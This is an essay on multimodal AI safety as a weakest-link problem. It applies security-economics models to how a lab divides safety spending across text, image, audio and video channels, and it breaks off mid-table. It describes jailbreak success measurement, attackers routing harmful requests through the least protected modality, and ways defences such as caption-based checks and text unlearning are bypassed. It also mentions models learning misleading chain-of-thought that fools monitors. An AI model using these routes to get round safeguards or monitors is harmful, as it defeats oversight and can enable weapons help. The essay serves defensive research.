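# Multimodal AI safety as a weakest-link problem in security economics

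## Input channels, safeguards and three ways effort adds up to safety

Multimodal AI systems accept several kinds of data, usually text, images, audio and video, and respond with text, speech or actions such as a web search. The companies that build them (labs) try to stop them from giving harmful help, such as with a weapon or a cyberattack. Someone who wants that help can ask for it through any kind of data the system accepts, and one success may be enough. Security economics, the study of how costs and incentives shape protection against attack, has models for systems with several ways in. In some, safety depends on the smallest effort among the parts, in others on the sum of the efforts or on the largest. Which of these models fits a multimodal system affects how a lab should divide its safety spending among the kinds of data the system accepts.

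### From pictures and sound to one shared model

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, image, audio or video. An input channel is a route by which data of one modality enters the system. A system can have several input channels for the same modality. For example, a chatbot that reads typed questions and fetches web pages has two input channels for text.

A language model cannot process pixels or sound waves directly. An encoder, a component trained for one or two modalities, first turns them into lists of numbers called representations. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the process in three steps. Each input Xᵢ passes through its own encoder, which gives Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ). A fusion step then combines the results into one joint representation, Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ), and an output stage produces the answer, Y = g(Z). All modalities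 share the fusion and output stages.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a current example. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces drawn from a vocabulary of 250,000. An audio encoder produces one representation for roughly every 160 milliseconds of sound. A vision encoder processes images and video frames, and the audio encoder processes the video's soundtrack. A shared model, the "Thinker", receives all these inputs as a single sequence. The Thinker writes text, and a second component turns the text into speech. The system can also search the web and call other software.

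The four modalities in such a system therefore share components. A flaw in Qwen's vision encoder could expose both images and video, and a safety measure inside the Thinker could protect every channel at once. But Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue in *SoK* that bringing different kinds of data into one shared space greatly enlarges the attack surface, the set of points open to attack. Research has covered that surface unevenly. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio, so any estimate of the audio channel's weakness rests on much less work.

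### Where safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. The earliest safeguards come in training, where developers can remove dangerous material from the data, reward the model for refusing harmful requests, and train it on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of the evidence, rates this last method as effective but incomplete, since one crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

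Input filters examine a request before the model answers it. A text filter cannot check a sound file unless another component first transcribes it, so a lab may need a separate filter, or at least separate training data, for each channel. Output monitors check what the system produces before it takes effect, whatever the input was, so they can back up the input filters. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about safeguards for Google's Gemini models, separate classifiers for inputs and outputs are now standard on the most advanced models. These classifiers add delay and use more compute when they have to read all the text. The paper's less compute-intensive alternative is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity.

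Other monitors read the model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, for signs of a harmful plan. These monitors can become unreliable if developers train the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, because the model may then learn to write misleading text. Finally, a lab can limit what the system can do. It can sandbox an AI agent so that the agent cannot, for example, post to the internet or edit files, and it can require a human to approve important steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, however, that a sandboxed agent cannot do jobs that require acting in the world.

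For someone dividing a budget, the most useful fact about a safeguard is how many channels it covers. An input filter for audio covers only one channel. A probe on the Thinker's internal activity or an output monitor is a shared defence, which protects several or all channels. Training falls between the two, since a model that has learned to refuse a typed request may or may not refuse the same request when it is spoken.

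Labs combine these measures. Anthropic, describing its model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, listed classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as separate layers. It also said that its cybersecurity classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and that it had made this margin wider than for earlier models. Blocking a harmless request or answer is called a false refusal. Safeguards can therefore burden ordinary users as well as costing money.

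### How to tell whether a safeguard works

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The effectiveness of jailbreaks is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published rates often measure different things. Some studies give the attacker one try at each harmful request, while others allow hundreds and count a success if any try works. If each try has a 0.01 probability of success and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98, so the same model could have a reported rate of 1% or 98% depending on how many tries the study allows.

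The judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful, can also shift the measured attack success rate. In a constructed example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give in to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge more often mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones on the first system and does the reverse on the second. Before concluding that a model's audio channel is weaker than its text channel, one would want to know that both tests allowed the same number of tries and that the judge made each kind of mistake equally often on both sets of answers.

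Break cost avoids the first of these problems by including the cost of repeated attempts. It is the amount an attacker can expect to spend to get past the safeguards by the cheapest route. If every attempt costs c dollars and succeeds independently with probability p, the expected cost of one success is c/p, so a channel whose safeguards fail on average once in a hundred one-dollar attempts has a break cost of $100.

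FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has measured something close to this on real systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what it would cost an attacker with the group's toolkit to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58. The group found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and FAR.AI expects that a skilled one would find many more vulnerabilities. The figures are best read as a comparison of models under one kind of attack, and they cover the cost of breaking a whole model, not its image or audio channel alone.

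### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

The three structures come from the economics of public goods, which are benefits, such as flood protection, that a whole community shares. Economists had assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities. The amount equals the smallest contribution when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, and the largest when there is a single overwhelming prize that anyone's effort might win.

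In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the same structures to the reliability and security of computer systems, using the example of a city under attack. If one wall protects the city and its strength depends on the combined work of all the builders, the structure is total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can come over at the lowest point, the structure is weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, the structure is best shot. Varian combines the efforts x₁, …, xₙ into a single quantity F. The probability that the system holds rises with F, though each further unit of F adds less than the one before.

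The practical difference lies in what one more unit of effort achieves. Take two builders whose efforts are 6 and 2:

| Structure | Formula for F | F at efforts 6 and 2 | One unit more on the 6 | One unit more on the 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total effort | x₁ + … + xₙ | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Best shot | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Under weakest link, the extra unit of effort helps only if it goes to the lower part of the wall. Under best shot, it helps only if it goes to the higher wall. Under total effort, it helps equally whoever does the work.

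Real systems can fall between these cases. In a correction to his article, Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula for the range between total effort and the weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight, so that X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . Setting every weight to 1 gives total effort, while a weight of 1 on the smallest contribution and 0 on the rest gives the weakest link. With weights of 1 and ½, the two builders above would score 2 + 3 = 5. A multimodal AI system probably needs some mixture, because each input filter protects a separate entrance while work on the shared model benefits all of them.

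Both economists were mainly interested in people who decide separately how much to contribute and who may leave the work to others. A lab that controls its whole budget does not have that problem, so it can use their formulas without their results about free riding, though the problem returns when several labs serve the same public. The lab does, however, face an opponent. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) analyses a contest in which attacker and defender each have a budget to divide, and the attacker needs only one breach. In equilibrium, the attacker puts its whole budget into a single vulnerability chosen at random, and the defender does as well as if it had faced an attacker whose budget was multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities. With four equally exposed channels, the attacker's budget would in effect be four times as large. This result depends on the channels being equally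 exposed, and a model's channels may not be.

### A weakest link is not quite a series system

The weakest link is easy to confuse with a related engineering idea, the series system. TU Delft's textbook chapter *System Reliability* defines a series system as one that fails if any component fails, such as a chain or a ring of dikes around one area. A parallel system has redundancy, such as a second ring of dikes inside the first, and fails only if all its components fail. Hausken's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory* (2002) links the engineering and economics literatures by treating reliability as a public good in series, parallel and summation systems, which correspond roughly to weakest link, best shot and total effort.

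The correspondence is rough because in a series system the stronger components still matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a model succeeds with probability 0.01 through text, 0.05 through images, 0.2 through audio and 0.1 through video. An attacker who makes one attempt, on the weakest channel, goes for audio, and the safeguards stop the attack with probability 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An attacker who tries all four channels once, with independent results, fails only if every channel holds:

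0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68

Suppose the lab halves the video risk from 0.1 to 0.05. This doesn't help against the attacker who tries only audio. Against the attacker who tries every channel, it raises the chance that the safeguards hold from 0.68 to about 0.71. Halving the audio risk instead would raise that chance to 0.76. If the two improvements cost the same, audio, the weakest channel, is still the best place to spend, but against this attacker spending on other channels also helps.

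That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the channels fail independently. TU Delft's chapter explains that a series system fails less often when its components tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where every attack that would get through text, images or video would also get through audio, trying the other three channels gains the attacker nothing and the figure returns to 0.8. Channels that feed one shared model could easily behave this way, at least in part, because a request the model never learned to refuse may succeed in any format.

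Repeated attempts, by contrast, raise the attacker's chance of success. Ten independent tries on the audio channel alone would all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A lab that cannot limit the number of tries therefore learns little from the success rate of a single try, which is a reason to state the problem in terms of break cost.

### A budget to divide

A small example will serve for comparing the different views on how to spend. All its numbers are invented. A lab has a model with one input channel for each of text, images, audio and video, and a safety budget of 135 units. One unit of spending adds $10,000 of break cost to the text channel, $4,000 to the image channel, and $2,000 each to audio and video. If the lab spends t, i, a and v units on them, the break costs of the channels in thousands of dollars are

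10t, 4i, 2a and 2v, with t + i + a + v = 135.

The example assumes that every channel starts with no protection, that the hundredth unit of spending adds as much protection as the first, and that spending on one channel does nothing for the others. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly. The example also leaves out false refusals, and it treats text as much cheaper to protect than sound or video, which measurements may or may not support.

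The lab must then decide how to divide the 135 units among the four channels. It must also work out whether the answer changes if it monitors outputs too, since an attacker who gets in through a poorly protected channel would still have to get the harmful result past the output check.

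## The case for spending on the least protected input

The simplest answer to the lab's problem is to find the channel that is easiest to attack and spend there until it is no longer the easiest. This assumes that attackers can put a request in any format and will pick the one that works. If so, any protection a channel has beyond that of the weakest one is wasted.

Many people who study or test multimodal systems reason this way. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that in such systems "attackers require only partial system access", and defenders can no longer assume they know which modality an attacker will use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) says that when an AI agent enforces its rules unevenly across input channels, "attackers can launder commands through the weakest channel".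 Companies that sell red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, agree. Dreadnode's *Multimodal Red Teaming* describes safety training as "unevenly distributed across modalities", and Enkrypt AI describes image attacks under the heading "Exploiting the Weakest Link". Both firms profit when customers worry about such gaps, but the gaps can be large. *Beyond Text* reports that some models that were almost perfectly safe on text alone gave in to more than 75% of attacks that used altered inputs.

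There is also a technical reason to expect uneven protection across inputs. According to Jain and colleagues, developers often train encoders on large collections of a single kind of data before joining them to a language model, and the encoders' existing weaknesses remain in the combined system. A flaw that researchers found years ago in image classifiers can therefore reappear in a chatbot that accepts images.

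Payment card fraud shows how quickly attackers can switch routes. According to Böhme and Moore (2010), when British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals kept cloning British cards and withdrew money at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and losses from purchases made without the physical card rose far above the banks' forecast.

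### How much protection a planner would buy

Varian works out what a single planner should do when safety depends on the least effort. Let V be the value of the system holding, xᵢ the protection on channel i, and cᵢ the cost of one unit of it. The planner maximises

P(min(x₁, …, xₙ))V − c₁x₁ − … − cₙxₙ,

where P is the probability that the system holds. Protection above the lowest level costs money and adds nothing, so the best plan gives every channel the same protection x. The planner then only has to choose x, and the best choice satisfies

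P′(x)V = c₁ + … + cₙ.

The left side is the value of a little more protection, and the right side is the cost of adding it to every channel at once. Under total effort, the planner would add protection only where it is cheapest, so the right side would be the smallest of the channels' costs instead of their sum. Varian concludes that the best plan is always less safe under weakest link than under total effort.

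Suppose, for illustration, that P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, V = 100, and every unit cost is 1. The probability of failure is then e⁻ˣ, and the rule becomes 100e⁻ˣ = n, so a planner with n channels accepts a failure probability of n/100.

| Channels | Protection on each | Total spending | Failure probability | Expected value minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 1% | 94.4 |
| 2 | 3.91 | 7.82 | 2% | 90.2 |
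| 3 | 3.51 | 10.52 | 3% | 86.5 |
| 4 | 3.22 | 12.88 | 4% | 83.1 |

A lab with four channels spends almost three times as much as a lab with one and still has four times the risk. Spending 18.4 units would bring the risk back down to 1%, but the extra 5.5 units would add only 3 units of expected value. Each added modality therefore lowers the lab's result. The fourth channel lowers it by about 3.4 units, so the lab should add that channel only if its other benefits are worth more than that.

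Adding channels lowers the best level of protection if V, the value of protecting the system, stays the same. In one of Varian's cases, V rises because each additional person who must contribute also benefits from the system. Value and cost then rise together, so the best level of protection doesn't change. For a lab worried about weapons, V stays the same, because a working set of instructions does the same harm whether someone typed or spoke the request.

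### Equal protection means unequal spending

In the running example, whose numbers are all invented, adding $1,000 of break cost takes 0.1 units of spending for text, 0.25 for images, and 0.5 each for audio and video. Adding it to all four takes 1.35 units. The budget of 135 units covers that 100 times, so the lab can bring every channel to $100,000 by spending

10 units on text, 25 on images, 50 on audio and 50 on video.

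Text gets the least money because it is the cheapest to protect. With an even split of 33.75 units per channel, an attack through text would cost $337,500, but an attacker could pay $67,500 to use audio or video instead.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) derive the same rule for computer networks in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*. Each route into the network has an attack surface w, which measures how hard it is to defend, and spending d on the route adds d/w to the attacker's cost. They compare this to blocking a hallway with bricks, where a wider hallway needs more bricks to reach the same height. With a budget B and surfaces that add up to Z, the best spending on each route is Bw/Z. For audio in the running example, this gives 135 × 0.5/1.35 = 50.

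Like the running example, the formula assumes that returns to spending never fall. Barth and colleagues defend this by arguing that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a roughly constant rate, but that argument may not apply to a model's image or audio safeguards. If returns fell faster on some channels than on others, equal protection would still be the goal under a strict weakest link, but the spending needed to reach it would change.

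When two channels tie for weakest, spending has to go to both to raise the lowest break cost. Starting from the even split, moving a unit of budget from text to audio doesn't raise it, because video is still at $67,500. Splitting that unit equally between audio and video raises it by $1,000. Once all four channels are level, an extra unit has to be spread over all of them, in the ratio 10 : 25 : 50 : 50, and adds only about $740.

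### Leaving a modality out

The lab can also choose not to offer a modality. Without video, each $1,000 of break cost across the remaining channels takes 0.85 units of budget instead of 1.35, so the same budget raises the break cost of every remaining channel to about $159,000. The table compares the choices, again with invented numbers.

| Choice | Units on text, images, audio, video | Lowest break cost |
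|---|---|---|
| All four, even split | 33.75, 33.75, 33.75, 33.75 | $67,500 |
| All four, equal break costs | 10, 25, 50, 50 | $100,000 |
| No video | 15.9, 39.7, 79.4, none | $159,000 |
| No audio or video | 38.6, 96.4, none, none | $386,000 |

To reach $159,000 with video included, the lab would need about 214 units of budget. Withholding video therefore improves safety as much as adding 79 units to the budget would, but the product loses some of its uses. A lab that considers only its safety budget will miss this option, because the decision to launch video is recorded elsewhere in its accounts.

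The gain is probably smaller than in the example, because channels can share components, as images and video do in Qwen3.5-Omni. If work on images partly protects video, video costs less to add and the lab saves less by leaving it out.

A defender can also isolate the rest of a system from a weak channel instead of strengthening or removing that channel. Hirshleifer's original example of a weakest link was an island where each inhabitant builds part of the sea dyke and the lowest part determines whether everyone floods. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an inhabitant who wants more protection can build a dyke around their own land, including the inland border. On a square island divided equally between two owners, a shared sea dyke has to cover four sides. If one owner encloses their own half, the two together build the equivalent of five sides,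 but the careful owner no longer depends on the careless one.

The equivalent for an AI system would be to accept that audio is weak and limit what a spoken request can trigger. The system might answer spoken questions but refuse to run code in response to them. To do this, it must keep a record of where each instruction came from after a component has turned sound into text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls for labels that record the origin and trustworthiness of converted content, and describes rules that survive conversion between modalities as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a model that merges all its inputs into one sequence has no reliable second defence behind a weak input, which gives some support to the weakest-link view.

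### If the minimum is only approximate

A strict minimum probably overstates how much security depends on the weakest channel, since the stronger channels still matter against an attacker who tries several. Richard Cornes extended Hirshleifer's analysis in 1993, and economists now use the term weaker-link good when effort above the lowest level still brings some benefit, but the benefit shrinks as the gap grows. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett 2006) applies this idea to keeping foreign species out of two regions.

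Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, use a smooth formula that can stand in for the minimum:

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/ρ) log(e^(−ρx₁) + … + e^(−ρxₙ)).

The larger ρ is, the closer the formula comes to the true minimum. It was chosen because it has a derivative everywhere, but it also helps check how much the lab's plan depends on a strict weakest link. The benefit of a little more protection on channel i is proportional to e^(−ρxᵢ), so strengthening an already strong channel still helps, but less than strengthening a weak one.

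Suppose ρ is 0.05, another invented number, with break costs measured in thousands of dollars. A channel that costs $20,000 more to break than another then counts for 37% as much. The best division of the 135 units becomes about 12.7 on text, 27.2 on images and 47.5 each on audio and video, with break costs of roughly $127,000, $109,000, $95,000 and $95,000. The lab should make the channels that are cheaper to protect somewhat stronger than the others, but this moves only about 5 of the 135 units. A much smaller ρ would move more. To estimate ρ, a lab would need to know how often attackers who fail through one channel then succeed through another.

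Adding a modality still reduces safety when the strict-minimum assumption is relaxed. If V is again 100 and the attacker tries each of four channels once, with independent results, the planner's best choice is about 4.6 units of protection per channel. Each channel then fails about 1% of the time, and at least one fails about 4% of the time. The risk is about the same as under the strict minimum, but total spending rises from 12.9 to about 18.

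### If the lab does not know which channel is weakest

A more serious objection is that the lab may not know where its weakest point is. In earlier red-teaming, the weak modalities varied from model to model. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) builds on that work and starts from the premise that a model's safety training works differently in different languages, although it also calls images "a persistent alignment weak point". The newest channel is not always the weakest, either. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) compared text and audio attacks on five models and found that text attacks had the highest average success rate.

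Dividing the budget based on a mistaken estimate can leave the system weaker than dividing it evenly. Suppose the lab in the running example believes that video is as cheap to protect as images. It will give video 30.7 units and expect to raise the break cost of all four channels to about $123,000. The true break cost of video will then be about $61,000, below the $67,500 that an even split would have achieved without any calculation.

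Böhme and Moore's "iterated weakest link" models this situation. A defender faces 25 possible attacks and can pay for a specific defence against each. The defender has an estimate of what each attack costs the attacker, but the true costs, which the attacker knows, differ from the estimates by a random amount with spread σ. In each round the attacker uses the cheapest attack that is still open, if it is profitable, and the defender can then pay to block it. The estimates start at $15,000 and rise by $1,000 from one attack to the next, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

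| Uncertainty σ | Defences, if all must be bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the eleven cheapest attacks and the attacker gives up. A defender who can invest only once buys a twelfth defence as insurance when there is a little uncertainty, but gives up when there is a lot, because it cannot tell which defences are worth buying. A defender who can invest again later does better by starting with few defences and adding more where attacks reveal weak points. At an uncertainty of σ = 1, this defender suffers more attacks but earns a 52.8% return on security spending, against 31.2% for the defender who must buy everything at once, because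 it spends less on unnecessary defences.

For a lab, the equivalent would be to release an audio channel with moderate safeguards, watch for jailbreaks, and fix what people find. How far it should rely on this approach depends on how much of the safeguards' cost is upfront. Böhme and Moore find that when defences have a large upfront cost, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them early. Safety training may fit this case if each new round means retraining and retesting a whole model, whereas a filter is easier to add later.

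The lab can also reduce its uncertainty before release. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work during development, which helps the defender learn more about its weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. Red-teaming each channel before launch could do the same for a lab. That would move the lab up a row or two in the table, towards the cases where buying more protection in advance is worthwhile. This is a reason to test every channel, including the ones the lab believes are strong.

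### When waiting is too dangerous

Waiting for attacks to reveal weak points makes sense in Böhme and Moore's model because the defender loses only $25,000 per attack on an asset worth $1 million, so it can afford several. But the defender counts only its own losses, and a lab that did the same would wait too long wherever the harm falls on other people.

Barth and colleagues model a defender that starts with no knowledge of the possible attack routes. After each attack, it moves some of its budget to the route the attacker used, with larger shifts towards routes that are easier to defend. Over time, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed plan made with full knowledge of the system. This strategy works if the defender can observe attacks, move its budget without penalty, and survive each attack. They write that reacting is unsuitable for catastrophic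 attacks because there is no "next round" in which the defender can use what it has learned.

Learning can also be slow. With four routes, each with an attack surface of 1, the theorem guarantees that after 100 attacks the attacker's average profit exceeds what the best fixed plan would have allowed by at most about 11% of the defender's budget. A bank can survive 100 attempts at card fraud while it adjusts, but even one successful attempt to get help with a biological weapon could do unacceptable harm.

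A rough rule for when to wait follows from comparing costs. Let C be the cost of protecting a channel now, q the probability that someone would break it if the lab waited, and L the harm done before the lab repairs it. Waiting costs q(L + C) on average, so it is cheaper than acting now only if

L < C(1 − q)/q.

If q is 0.1, waiting makes sense only if the harm from a breach would be less than nine times the cost of protection. Protecting audio in the running example costs 50 units, so with these invented numbers the limit is 450 units, a little over three times the lab's whole safety budget. The harm from many kinds of misuse might fall below that limit, but the harm from a weapon that could kill thousands of people would not, even if q were much smaller.

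The case for acting early is stronger when attackers keep their successes secret. People who share a jailbreak as a joke help the lab find it, but someone who has obtained help with a weapon has good reason to stay quiet, and the lab may not notice the breach in time to repair anything. If the lab has published the model's weights, it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. On the weakest-link view, the lab must therefore bring every channel up to the same standard against the most dangerous kinds of help before release, and hold back any channel that falls short.

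## The case for defences shared by all inputs

The input channels of a system such as Qwen3.5-Omni all lead into one model, so a lab can spend its budget on strengthening that model. This differs from the weakest-link view, in which the lab must strengthen each channel separately. If a single improvement to the model protects text, images, audio and video together, the lab doesn't have to pay for the same protection four times. The lab still aims to raise the lowest break cost, but the best way to spend the budget may be very different.

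### How strong a shared defence has to be

In the running example, whose numbers are all invented, spreading one unit of budget over the four channels' separate defences raises every channel's break cost by 1/(0.1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5) thousand dollars, or about $740. A shared defence is therefore a better use of that unit if it raises every channel's break cost by more than this amount.

A shared defence can be the better purchase even if it adds less to each channel per unit than that channel's own filter. A unit spent on any single channel adds at least $2,000 to that channel. If a unit of shared defence adds $1,000 to every channel, spending all 135 units on it brings each channel to $135,000, compared with $100,000 from separate defences.

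Returns on a shared defence will probably fall as the lab spends more. Suppose the first unit adds $4,000 to every channel and each later unit adds about 2.5% less than the one before. The lab should then buy about 67 units, the point at which another would add only $740. By then every channel has gained about $130,000. Spreading the remaining 68 units over the channels' own defences adds another $50,000. The total of $180,000 is more than the lab could get from separate defences alone, and more than the roughly $154,000 it could get from the shared defence alone.

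Much depends on which channels the defence really covers:

| Channels covered | A unit must add at least this much to each |
|---|---|
| All four | $740 |
| Audio and video | $1,000 |
| Text, images and video | $1,180 |
| Text and images | $2,860 |

Audio and video are expensive to protect in this example, so a defence that leaves them out saves the lab little, but most experiments on shared defences have tested text and images. The arithmetic also assumes that an attacker who gets past the shared defence still has to pay the full cost of beating the channel's own defence. If one flaw defeated both, the combination would be weaker than the sum of the two.

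### Safety training that carries over from text

Most safety training uses text, because harmful examples are harder to collect in other modalities. Even weak carry-over to those modalities would be valuable. In the running example, a unit spent on text adds $10,000 to the text channel. If 8% of that carried over, the unit would also add $800 each to images, audio and video, as much as spending it directly on those three would add.

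Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, gave a reason to expect text-only safety training to also protect against attacks that use images, because models that accept both fuse all their inputs into the space in which they represent language. They tested this with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove harmful knowledge or behaviour. Unlearning on text alone cut the attack success rate to below 8%, both for text attacks and for attacks that combined text with images. Adding multimodal training data brought no benefit and took up to six times as much computation.

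Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested carry-over in both directions on three older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their training minimised the quantity

−0.5 × (error on harmful answers) + (error on refusals) + (change on harmless inputs),

which pushes the model away from harmful answers and towards refusals while keeping its other behaviour the same. After unlearning on text, fewer than 5% of harmful requests presented as images succeeded on any of the models. Unlearning on images carried over less well. Of 72 harmful text requests, a safety classifier judged that 10 still succeeded on the model LLaVA, 7 on IDEFICS and 2 on InstructBLIP. A cruder measure, which counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, put LLaVA's failure rate at 40%, partly because it counted incoherent answers.

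The protection that text training provided was also shallow. When Balaji and colleagues presented harmful requests in a wider range of image styles, they recovered up to 58–69% of the behaviour the training had suppressed. They suggest that the models had learned to refuse without losing the underlying knowledge.

To fix this, they trained only the parts of the model that matter most for carry-over. They used a small set of examples from the other modality to estimate how strongly each part links harmful examples in one modality to behaviour in the other, then trained the top 30% or 50%. Of the 72 text requests, one now succeeded on LLaVA and none on the other two models, and the success rate of the varied image attacks fell to near zero. On models of this size, the extra step improved carry-over and added only 4–9% to training time, though 72 requests is a small test.

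Some of the evidence may overstate how well safety training on text carries over to images. *VLSBench* (2024) showed that models given simple training on text did well on popular multimodal safety tests because the written question was often enough to justify a refusal, so a model could pass without understanding the image.

### Strengthening refusal inside the model

A lab can also act on the shared representation directly. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, recorded a model's internal activity when it refused harmful text and when it accepted harmless text. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a "refusal direction" d. While the model processes a new input, they change its activity h to

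h + α⟨h, d⟩d,

where ⟨h, d⟩ measures how far h already points towards refusal and α sets the strength of the push. An input that leans towards refusal leans further after the change.

At first this made the models refuse harmless images too, in one case 96.4% of them, because images in general produced activity that leaned towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the average activity on randomly coloured images and subtracting it. They also limited the push to inputs that still leaned towards refusal. The corrected method used no harmful images or videos, yet it raised refusals of both:

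| Model | Harmful images refused, before and after | Harmless images refused, after | Harmful videos refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2%, 43.3% | 1.3% | not tested |
| Molmo2 | 0.2%, 68.1% | 7.3% | 28.8%, 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2%, 70.4% | 10.3% | 4.7%, 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2%, 78.5% | 2.2% | 28.8%, 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9%, 51.1% | 0.6% | 26.2%, 78.2% |

The method carried over strongly to video on three of the four models tested, but weakly on InternVL 3.5. On one model, Qwen3.5, it also lowered accuracy on MMMU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 50.8% to 38.2%. A lab would need to measure both effects on its own model before moving money away from a video filter.

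Another option is a single, separate filter that covers every modality. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes one for text, images, video and audio that scored 86% on average at detecting harmful requests. Extending it to video and audio did not weaken its checks on text and images. *OMNIGUARD* (2025), which covers many languages as well as images and audio, detected harmful audio with 82–99% accuracy, depending on the benchmark. These results are encouraging for audio, the least researched channel, but accuracy on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence of how well a filter would withstand an attacker who keeps trying until something gets through.

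### Turning images and speech into text

A lab with good text safeguards can also convert other inputs into text and apply those safeguards to the result. Gou and colleagues proposed one such defence for images in 2024, called ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"). The model answers as usual and then judges whether its own answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the model writes a caption for the image and answers again using only the request and the caption. A query with an image takes two model calls if the first answer passes and four if it doesn't.

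Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, measured ECSO's cost and token use on five commercial models. On the median model, ECSO made a query cost about 1.4 times as much and use about 1.7 times as many tokens, the small pieces into which models divide their inputs and outputs. These averages include queries without an image, for which ECSO makes no extra calls, so the increases per image query are probably larger. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) notes that ECSO needs no preparation before use but slows the system.

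ECSO causes few false refusals. In tests by D'Incà and colleagues, models using it refused at most 0.5% of harmless images. When Zhang and colleagues attached an irrelevant image to harmless text requests, models refused 14–81% of the requests with ECSO and 20–79% without it, so the irrelevant image caused most of these refusals.

D'Incà and colleagues found that ECSO raised Molmo2's refusal rate for harmful images from 0.2% to 37%, but added at most 5 percentage points for the other four models. They explain that ECSO can miss a danger that only the image shows, because the model is not given the image when it judges its own answer.

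ECSO also runs only when a query includes an image. Zhang and colleagues tested it against harmful requests disguised within text. On OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, one kind of disguised request succeeded 68% of the time when sent alone, but only 4% of the time when an irrelevant image was attached and triggered ECSO's checks. ECSO had protected the image channel and left text, supposedly the safe channel, as the easier way in. To become a shared defence, it would have to run on every query, and the lab would have to pay for the extra calls.

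The equivalent step for speech is to transcribe the recording and check the transcript. This should work when the harm is in the words, but it will miss anything the transcript leaves out, such as a background sound that changes what the speaker is asking for.

### One target instead of four

Game theory offers another way to estimate what shared protection is worth. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, start from the classical weakest-link contest. A defender with budget X and an attacker with budget Y divide their resources among n targets, and the defender wins only if it at least matches the attacker on every one. Both sides can randomise, and the budgets limit what they spend on average. If both play as well as possible, the defender's chance of winning depends only on α = nY/X:

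1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if α is greater than 1.

The defender picks a level of effort at random between 0 and 2X/n and applies it to all n targets, so its total effort averages X. An attack of size y on one target then succeeds with probability y ÷ (2X/n), as long as y is no larger than 2X/n. Since the attacker's average effort is limited to Y, it wins with probability nY/(2X), which is α/2, the first part of the formula. Attacking several targets doesn't help, because they all have the same protection and only the largest attack matters. When α is above 1, the defender does better to leave everything undefended part of the time and defend more strongly the rest of the time.

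If the defender has twice the attacker's budget, the results are:

| Targets | α | Chance that the defender wins |
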